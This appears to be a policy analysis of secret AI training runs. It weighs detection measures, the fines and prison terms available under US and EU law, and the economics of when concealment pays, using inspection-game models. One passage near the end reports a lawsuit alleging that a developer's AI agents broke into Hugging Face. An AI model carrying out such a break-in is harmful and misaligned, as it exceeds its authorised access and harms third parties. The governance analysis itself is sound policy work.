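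Finishing training sooner reduces only the risk from people, and only if the team stays the same size. An owner who wants to finish in a quarter of the time needs at least four times as many sites, so the number of site-years does not fall, and the owner must buy four times as many chips. Rahman expects that some owners, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs despite the risk.

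### Detection rates for smuggling, tax evasion and fraud

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate uses a median detection chance of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. The main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. In the model above, a 25 percent chance of detection corresponds to a risk × exposure of 0.29. The wider interval corresponds to values from 0.11 to 1.6, a factor of 15.

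Epoch AI's figure is the share of smuggled computing power that is discovered, not the share of smugglers who are caught. A few big cases can strongly affect it, and the alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for half of the known total.

Discovery can also come too late to stop a training run. In the Supermicro case, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2026. A ten-month training run on those servers could have finished by then. Under today's rules, 25 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of the chance of detecting a run in time to stop it. A treaty with its own inspectors might raise that chance.

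Nuclear arms control gives some reason to expect that monitoring would catch secret AI training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation, although weaker earlier systems missed some. But there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three and inspectors caught them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, because at that rate inspectors would catch all three about 5 percent of the time. Violations that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

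### How a memory limit raises both the cost and the risk

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally required owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. An unregistered site could still hold a larger model by using chips with far more memory than an H100 for the same computing power. MIRI has therefore added a second limit. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the change, under which owners would also have to register any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

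Rahman estimates that the limit would shrink the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. This is why hardware for a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50 percent more, or $46 million instead of $31 million, and why matching the original model's quality would take about five times as many sites. (MIRI's earlier announcement said that the cost would nearly double.)

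The added risk of discovery from using more sites may deter an owner more than the cost of the extra hardware. At 1 discovery per 1,000 site-years, going from 34 sites to 170 raises the chance that someone discovers at least one site over two years from 7 to 29 percent. If discovery would cost the owner $500 million, the expected penalty rises by about $110 million, compared with $15 million for the extra hardware.

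The rule would affect few other people. Rahman says ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay well below the limit.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman rated six measures by how well they would work against companies and other private groups, how well they would work against states, and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are judgments, not measured probabilities.

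| Measure | Against companies | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

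A **chip registry** would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. It works especially well against scattered training, which wastes computation and therefore needs more chips. Rahman's 10^25 run uses 544. If inspectors checked 20,000 of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips at random, they would have a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of those 544 and finding it missing. With 100,000 checks, the chance would be 93 percent. A run at one site needs only about a quarter as many chips for an equally good model, so 20,000 checks would have just a 12 percent chance of picking one. A missing chip would only be a reason to investigate further, since chips also break and get lost.

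The calculation assumes that the chips were on the registry to begin with. Future chips could help by confirming their own location. A server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the maximum distance to the chip. Rahman notes that chips already in use lack this feature and that many can't be upgraded, so the gap will remain until those chips are no longer used.

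**Whistleblower programs.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Baker and colleagues report that these rewards came to $600 million in 2023. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes extending such rewards to reports of secret training runs. A program like this needs no new hardware and could start immediately.

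Neither Rahman nor Baker and colleagues estimate how much rewards would increase the number of reports. If rewards raised the FBI rate tenfold, the chance that the small operation's own staff would expose it would rise from 2.4 to 22 percent. Rewards would be much less effective against a state's secret project, because a foreign program can't easily reach or protect the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require all relevant employees to visit an office run by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

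The United States and Russia made 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, random inspections of data centers would find very little. Each of the about 20,000 data centers above 0.1 MW would have roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of being inspected in a given year, and a site with 16 chips is too small to be among them. Inspectors would need leads from a registry, purchase records or informants. They would also have to visit several suspected sites at once, since newer training methods can continue after some sites are lost.

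Deciding how many inspections are enough is partly political. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that in talks on a nuclear test ban, the number of inspections each government proposed reflected how much uncertainty it would accept. Governments couldn't agree, and the resulting treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### How confident researchers are about finding hidden computing

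Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about tracking chips and talking to people than about searching for buildings. They think states could eventually verify how known data centers use their chips, though much of the technology still needs work. For hidden sites, they treat satellite images and inspections only as supplements, because a careful owner could evade them. They expect whistleblower programs and chip tracking to remain useful even when a training run uses many small sites. But they call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work "unclear", since it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. AI could also reduce the number of people a project needs.

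Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Rahman's 10^26 run, with about 75,000 chips, is well within that range, but the 10^25 run, with 544, is below it.

Good monitoring of known data centers achieves little if hidden ones are hard to find. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational owner will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of secret runs in declared data centers but only 25 percent at hidden sites, the owner will use a hidden site and face a 25 percent chance of being caught.

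Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including one by Baker and colleagues and one in a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both of these include chip registries, satellite and aerial images, whistleblower protection and interviews. Harack and colleagues add monitoring of power use, while Baker and colleagues add electronic intelligence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, none of the eight addresses whether its measures would still work as violations come to need less computing.

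Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden computing is the part of a treaty most likely to fail. They are more confident about tracking new chips, because so few companies can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the factory. If that worked, only chips sold before the treaty could supply a hidden site. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

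## What a company risks in law and reputation

A company caught hiding a training run would face fines of a few million dollars under American state law, far less than a large run costs. European fines could be more than twenty times the cost of the run, and misleading investors could cost even more. Individuals could go to prison, though not under the AI laws.

### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A training run at the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $60 million, so it would take about 60 violations at the maximum penalty to match the cost of the run.

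A hidden run might involve only a handful of violations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. A developer that keeps the model for its own use must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months, if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Leaving the hidden model out of a year's four summaries would cost at most $4 million, if a court treated each omission as one violation. False statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of the company's own safety framework could add to that.

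The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model of this size must also publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Legislators considered much larger penalties. An amendment cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum explains that SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a $60 million run, the caps would have been $6 million and $18 million.

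New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that these maximums were ten times higher before an amendment brought the act closer to California's law.

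The European Union can impose much larger fines because it ties them to a company's size. Under the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, about OpenAI's current annual rate, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 25 times the cost of a 10^26 run and 250 times the cost of a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even the €15 million limit for small companies is more than twice the $6 million cost of the 10^25 run.

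The Commission can fine a company for negligence, so it wouldn't have to prove that the company hid the run on purpose. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect information in reply to a formal request.

Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the amount. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but the record €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 was about 1 percent of Meta's revenue. One percent of $50 billion in revenue would be $500 million, still over eight times the cost of the 10^26 run.

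Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". A company that had misread the rules could expect that treatment, but one that had concealed a training run would have a weaker case for it.

### Export controls and misled investors

US export controls restrict where chips go, so a company would violate them by shipping chips to a secret site abroad without a required license, but not by hiding a run on lawfully bought chips inside the United States. The maximum administrative penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to *Penalties*, a page by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. At Rahman's price of about $50,000 per H100, illegally exporting 10,000 of them could bring a penalty of about $1 billion.

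BIS sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment the company had illegally shipped to China. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China.

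The House Select Committee on the CCP nevertheless concluded that weak enforcement and limited penalties fail to deter violations. A simple calculation supports this. If a smuggler has a 25 percent chance of being caught and would then pay twice the value of the goods, the expected fine is half their value. The markup on chips in China was also about half their value in July 2025, and roughly nine times that by December 2026. A bill in Congress would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the goods (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025), but the expected fine would still be far below the recent markup.

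Publicly traded companies also risk lawsuits from investors. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The size of that offering gives an idea of what a listed developer could owe if it hid a training run, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for important false statements in the document it files before selling shares, even if it didn't intend to deceive. Investors can recover the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth after the truth comes out. Suppose a developer raised $81 billion after falsely stating that it complied with all AI laws, and the discovery pushed its shares 10 percent below the offering price. Investors could claim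 up to $8.1 billion. The company would owe less if it proved that something else caused part of the fall, and nothing under this section if the shares were still above the offering price.

For statements made after the offering, investors usually rely on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important, and that they lost money as a result. The Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. Staying silent would be difficult, because listed companies have to describe their main legal risks to investors.

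A court might decide that a $60 million training run is too small to matter to investors in a company with $50 billion in revenue. Investors would care much more about a possible $1.5 billion fine or the loss of the right to sell a leading model in Europe.

The table sets an example of each penalty against the $60 million cost of a declared run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Maximum for the company | Example | Multiple of the run's cost |
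|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Four violations: $4 million | 0.07 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Four violations: $10 million | 0.17 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Turnover of $50 billion: $1.5 billion | 25 |
| US export controls | Twice the transaction's value, or $374,474 | 10,000 H100s: $1 billion | 17 |
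| US Securities Act, Section 11 | Investors' losses below the offering price | 10% of an $81 billion offering: $8.1 billion | 135 |

### Prison for individuals

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged three people but not the company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Liaw, the co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and sent many of them on to China. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to five years each.

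According to the indictment, the three also deceived Supermicro's compliance staff. They allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for an audit and later used some for a government inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial number labels with a hair dryer.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro has said its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

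Prison can deter people when a fine on their employer doesn't, because managers have to serve their own sentences. Shareholders pay the company's fine, often years after the managers responsible have collected their bonuses or left, and a large company can treat a $4 million penalty as a business expense. A secret training run also needs many people to cooperate, and each has to decide whether the job is worth the risk. The threat of prison also makes the secret harder to keep, because prosecutors can offer lighter sentences to those who testify.

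Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for prison, and Article 101 only allows fines on providers. Executives would more likely go to prison for what they did to keep the run secret. Lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison, and falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one also carries up to 20 years. These federal laws would generally not cover a false report sent only to California.

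Managers caught misreporting their company's finances are more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison, so maximum sentences are a poor guide to what happens in practice. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for misleading financial reports between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs and 28 percent had faced criminal charges and penalties. Jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

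Longer prison sentences may not deter much more. In a review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may calculate more carefully. But a 20-year maximum sentence will hardly worry someone who feels sure that nobody will find the training run.

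### When customers and investors punish a company

Share prices usually fall when a company's misconduct becomes public. Part of the fall reflects expected fines and lawsuits. If the company had exaggerated its profits, another part corrects a price that was too high. Economists treat the rest as the reputational loss, which is the value of the business the company will lose, or the extra costs it will bear, because others trust it less.

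Reputational losses after financial fraud are large. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misleading financial reports. On average, the companies lost 38 percent of their market value when the news came out, while legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 to legal penalties, and $2.71 to reputational damage, which was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

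Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that environmental violations, by contrast, caused an average reputational loss close to zero. Polluters' share prices also fell, but only by about as much as their legal penalties.

Companies probably lose reputation when they harm the people they do business with. An investor who has read false accounts will doubt the next set and demand a higher return. Suppliers may ask for payment in advance, and customers may worry that the company is lying about its products too. Pollution mostly harms neighbors, who may never have bought anything from the company, so its customers can disapprove and still expect the product to work.

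British evidence supports this explanation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied companies that financial regulators had penalized. Reputational losses averaged about nine times the fines, but only companies that had wronged their customers or investors suffered such losses.

A hidden training run could fall on either side of this line. If the company's accounts are accurate and the model works as advertised, hiding the run mainly wrongs regulators and the public, as pollution does, and the reputational loss might be small. If the company has told investors that it complies with the law, or told customers a false story about how it made the model, the loss is more likely to resemble those in the fraud studies.

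Regulators could order an undeclared model off the market, which gives business customers another reason to leave. A company that has built its software around a model needs it to remain available, so it might switch to a safer supplier even if it doesn't care how the developer trained the model.

Share prices can fall sharply even when prosecutors don't charge the company. Supermicro's shares fell about 12 percent in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests, Fortune (2026) reported, and fell sharply the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Investors also had reason to expect lower sales and further investigations, so the fall doesn't measure reputational damage alone. Gerut reports that Supermicro has since disclosed a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

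### Volkswagen's diesel case

Volkswagen hid a violation from regulators for years with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. It had installed the software in about 11 million diesel cars. After US authorities made this public in September 2015, Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €32 billion in fines, repairs, compensation and legal expenses. That is about 16 percent of its 2014 revenue, over five times the share that the EU's AI Act allows as a fine.

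Most of Volkswagen's losses from the diesel scandal were legal costs rather than lost customers. In 2016, the year after the scandal broke, the company sold about 10.3 million vehicles, more than any other carmaker. Volkswagen had deceived buyers by advertising the diesels as clean, but much of the money went to buying back their cars or compensating them, which turned some of what might have been reputational damage into legal costs.

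Much of what Volkswagen paid depended on the number of cars it had sold. An AI developer that sold a covertly trained model to millions of customers might face similar claims for refunds. A developer that used the model only for its own research would have no buyers to compensate, so it would probably pay far less than Volkswagen did.

Individuals went to prison as well. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who had helped mislead US regulators, to seven years. A German court sentenced two other former managers to prison in 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke.

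### Losses particular to AI developers

AI developers depend on a small number of chip and cloud suppliers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can take away a violator's export privileges, for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions, and other businesses are then barred from taking part in export transactions with it. A developer under such an order could no longer receive American chips at its data centers abroad. A cloud provider could also end its contract with a customer that had used its servers for an illegal run, which would interrupt the customer's products as well as its training. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in the developers that rent their servers, and would lose money by cutting those developers off.

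**Government contracts.** US agencies can bar a company from new federal contracts for fraud or other conduct that shows a lack of business integrity, usually for up to three years. The government barred BP from new contracts for 16 months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. An AI developer with large defense contracts could lose more from such a ban than from any state fine.

Researchers can leave quickly because competitors want to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. They were protesting against the board rather than lawbreaking, but the episode showed how fast a developer could lose nearly its entire staff. A scandal over a secret training run might drive away fewer people, especially if many employees had approved of it.

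Companies buy liability insurance for their directors and executives, which usually pays for lawyers. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, and an insurer may cancel a policy if the company concealed important facts when applying. Someone who planned a secret training run therefore couldn't rely on insurance to cover the consequences.

A regulator might also make the company delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required the photo app developer Everalbum to delete face recognition models. Everalbum had built them with users' photos after misleading users about how it used the images. A similar order would leave a company that had trained a model in secret with nothing from the training except what its staff had learned.

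The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order on privacy.

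California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This lawsuit and the FTC's investigation make it harder for a developer to assume that authorities would overlook a serious violation because the company is large or economically important, though neither case concerns a hidden training run and neither has yet produced a penalty.

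## When hiding a run pays for a company

Hiding a training run pays only if it leaves the company better off than its best lawful choice would. If the law only requires disclosure, the company can usually declare the same run at little cost, so hiding it isn't worth even a small extra expense. If the law bans the run, the best lawful choice may be to have no model at all, and a company might accept paying several hundred percent more to train in secret.

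### The break-even premium

Suppose at first that hiding costs nothing extra and nobody is ever caught. The company's profit is then V − C, where V is the value of the hidden model and C is what the run would cost if declared. V is the value that remains after any losses from delay and secrecy. If W is the profit from the company's best lawful choice, the value gained by hiding is

**G = (V − C) − W**

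Two things reduce this gain. The extra resources cost C times the cost premium, and the expected penalty is p × L, where p is the detection probability. L is everything the company loses if caught, including fines, lost business and the value of the model if the authorities take it away. The break-even premium, B, is the premium at which nothing remains of the gain:

**B = (G − pL) / C**

If a company gains $50 million by hiding a $60 million run and faces an expected penalty of $20 million, B is (50 − 20) / 60, or 50 percent. Hiding the run pays only if secrecy adds less than 50 percent to its cost. If the expected penalty is larger than the gain, B is negative, and hiding doesn't pay even if secrecy adds no cost.

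### One run under four rules

The values in this example are illustrative. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year does a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $60 million if declared. The model is worth $600 million whether the run is hidden or declared, which is the gross profit from raising revenue by 4 percent for one year at a 30 percent margin. The probability of detection is 25 percent in every case, and complying with a disclosure law costs $2 million.

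A company caught hiding a run loses $4 million under California's law, the maximum for four violations, and $500 million, or 1 percent of revenue, under the European Union's. Under either the cap or the ban, it loses $500 million and the model.

| Rule | Profit from best lawful choice | Value gained by hiding | Expected penalty | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, small fines (California) | $538 million | $2 million | $1 million | 2% |
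| Disclosure, large fines (EU) | $538 million | $2 million | $125 million | −205% |
| Cap that allows a smaller model | $300 million | $240 million | $275 million | −58% |
| Ban, with no lawful model | 0 | $540 million | $275 million | 442% |

Under California's law, the company would save $2 million by not complying and lose $1 million in expected fines, for a net gain of $1 million. That wouldn't cover a hidden site, which would add about 8 percent, or $5 million, to the cost of the run. Using a data center the authorities already know about might add almost nothing. But the model earns $1.6 million a day, so losing one day of sales to secrecy would cancel the gain.

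Hiding a run at an 8 percent premium would pay only if declaring it cost at least about $6 million. Declaring could cost far more than that if it led to a delay. Suppose California adopted the mandatory independent testing that its government has recommended, and the tests delayed the model's release by a month. The company would lose $50 million in profit, and the break-even premium would rise to 85 percent with fines at their current level.

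Under the ban, the company could afford the 40 to 90 percent premium for spreading the run over 19 sites of about 200 kilowatts each. It could not afford to use sites below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, where the premium for a run this large is at least 1,000 percent. The ban would therefore deter this company only if inspectors had a good chance of finding the 200-kilowatt sites.

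A company has less incentive to cheat if the cap still allows it to train a useful model. In the third row, the company can earn $300 million from a smaller, lawful model, and hiding the larger one doesn't pay at any premium. At a premium of 40 percent, hiding would pay only if the lawful model earned less than about $240 million.

These results depend heavily on what the hidden model is worth, and a ban could raise that value by holding back law-abiding competitors. Under the ban, each additional $100 million of value raises the break-even premium by 125 percentage points. Hiding doesn't pay at all if the model is worth less than about $250 million.

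For small runs, the expected penalty matters more than the extra cost of secrecy. The 10^25 run at tiny hidden sites with black-market chips costs nearly $30 million in total, while a 25 percent chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $125 million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version of this calculation for companies that handle personal data. In this version, a company complies if compliance costs less than the probability of detection multiplied by the fine and other losses. Covert training also carries the cost of secrecy, which gives a company another reason to comply.

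### Becker's model of crime and punishment

The break-even formula applies an idea that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if it offers more than the best other use of the same time and resources. The expected benefit is

**p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)**

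Here Y is the income from the offense, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the benefit the person gets from a given income. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the formula simplifies to Y − pf. In a later essay, Becker pointed out that rational criminals would be willing to spend up to the value of what they steal in order to commit the crime. The break-even premium likewise measures how much a company would be willing to spend on secrecy.

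Becker then asked how a government should choose p and f. Society bears the damage from crime and the expense of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Catching more offenders takes more police and judges, but fines cost society almost nothing beyond collection, because the state receives what the offender pays.

If offenders care only about their average loss, the cheapest way for a government to deter them is with rare but very large fines. A 50 percent chance of losing $550 million has the same expected cost as a 5 percent chance of losing $5.5 billion. The second policy requires catching only a tenth as many offenders, so the government could save most of its spending on inspectors.

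Offenders' attitudes to risk change this result. If they dislike risk, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters them more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, which makes rare, severe penalties even more attractive to the government. If they enjoy risk, raising the chance of conviction deters them more.

### Where larger fines stop working

A company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because it wouldn't have to pay for most of them.

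Suppose a start-up would have $100 million left after paying for the covert run in the example above. If caught under the ban, it would lose this money and the $600 million model, so its expected penalty is $175 million instead of $275 million. Its break-even premium rises from 442 to 608 percent. Raising the fine from $500 million to $5 billion would make no difference to the start-up.

The problem is smaller when obeying the law removes liability completely. Shavell compared strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they were careless. People with limited assets take proper care more often under the negligence rule, because taking care then frees them from all liability, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

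A duty to declare can deter much poorer companies than a ban can. It works like the negligence rule, since a company that declares its run owes no fine. At a 25 percent detection probability, a company needs only $8 million in assets for a large fine to outweigh the $2 million cost of complying. Under the ban, the same company would need about $1.6 billion in assets in addition to the model to be deterred, even if secrecy cost nothing.

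Shavell (2005) considered requiring anyone who wants to engage in a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets. For AI, this would have to be a requirement for owning chips, because a company that hides its training run would not ask for permission to train.

**Managers and shareholders.** The people who decide to hide a run may gain from it even when the company loses. Under the cap in the table, hiding costs the company an average of $35 million before any premium. But suppose a manager would get a $2 million bonus if the run stayed secret and lose $5 million in future pay if it were discovered. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the manager's expected gain is $1.5 million and expected loss is $1.25 million, which leaves the manager $250,000 ahead on average.

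A manager who faces prison, however, may refuse to take part in a run that would profit shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. A regulator who considers only the company's profit could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Raising the fine for a hidden run may not deter companies more, because judges and regulators may be less willing to impose it. They may demand stronger evidence before imposing an enormous fine, and they may hesitate to bankrupt a company whose products many people use or that their government considers strategically important. If doubling a fine from $500 million to $1 billion halves the chance that a court will impose it, the expected penalty stays the same.

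Fines may not need to be extremely large if larger violations are easier to detect. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) examines companies that train their models on answers from a competitor's model. In its analysis, copying more text raises the chance of detection, and a limited penalty can stop the copying entirely.

The same reasoning could apply to hidden training runs, because larger runs need more chips, sites and staff. A company might then break a limit by a small amount but not by a large one. A flat fine would weaken this effect, since a company would pay the same amount however far it exceeded the limit.

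### When inspectors react to the penalty

Becker's model assumes the government chooses the chance of being caught. But inspectors have limited budgets and may inspect less when they expect companies to obey. Inspection games are mathematical models of how inspectors and companies respond to each other. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

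Suppose a company can declare a run or hide it, while an agency decides whether to inspect. An inspection costs $2 million and always finds a hidden run in time to prevent harm. An undetected run does harm that the agency values at $20 million. The company gains $100 million if it hides the run successfully and loses $400 million if caught.

| | Company declares | Company hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency inspects** | Company: 0; agency: −$2 million | Company: −$400 million; agency: −$2 million |
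| **Agency doesn't inspect** | Company: 0; agency: 0 | Company: +$100 million; agency: −$20 million |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always declared, the agency would save money by not inspecting. The company would then start hiding its runs, which would give the agency a reason to inspect again. The only stable outcome, called a mixed Nash equilibrium, is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

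If the agency inspects 20 percent of the time, the company does equally well on average by hiding or declaring, because an 80 percent chance of gaining $100 million balances a 20 percent chance of losing $400 million. If the company hides 10 percent of the time, the agency does equally well on average by inspecting or not, because a 10 percent chance of $20 million in harm equals the $2 million cost of an inspection.

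Now suppose the legislature raises the company's loss from $400 million to $900 million. The agency then has to inspect only 10 percent of the time to keep the company indifferent. But the agency's costs and benefits haven't changed, so the company still hides 10 percent of its runs. The share of runs that are hidden and never found rises from 8 to 9 percent because the agency inspects less often.

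Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, also concluded that for crime in general, under a wide range of conditions, a heavier penalty reduces law enforcement and leaves the crime rate unchanged. To reduce crime, a government has to change the incentives of the police. In the example, cutting the cost of an inspection from $2 million to $1 million would halve the share of hidden runs to 5 percent.

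Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same result in a pair of more complicated models, one where each side lacks some information about the other and one where the players have more than two options.

### Why penalties may still work

The result holds only if the agency gains nothing from a larger fine. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a larger fine lowers both.

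With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the operator checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent don't pay. Doubling the fine halves both shares. Avenhaus reports that Munich's rate of checks roughly matched the formula, although the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers learned to recognize the inspectors.

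Fines can have a similar effect even if AI regulators do not keep the money. If whistleblowers receive a share of the penalty, as they do for financial violations in the United States, a larger fine gives them a stronger reason to report a hidden run.

An agency may also be unable to reduce its inspections quickly. If it has already hired enough inspectors to check 20 percent of the time, and the company's loss when caught rises to $900 million, hiding a run would lose the company $100 million on average. The company would then declare every run until the agency cut its staff.

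### Committing to inspections in advance

The paradox disappears if the agency can commit to an inspection rate and the company believes it. In the example, the agency could announce that it will inspect at random slightly more than 20 percent of the time. The company would then do better by always declaring. The agency's expected cost would fall from $2 million to about $0.4 million, because it would pay for fewer inspections than if it always inspected and would suffer no harm from hidden runs.

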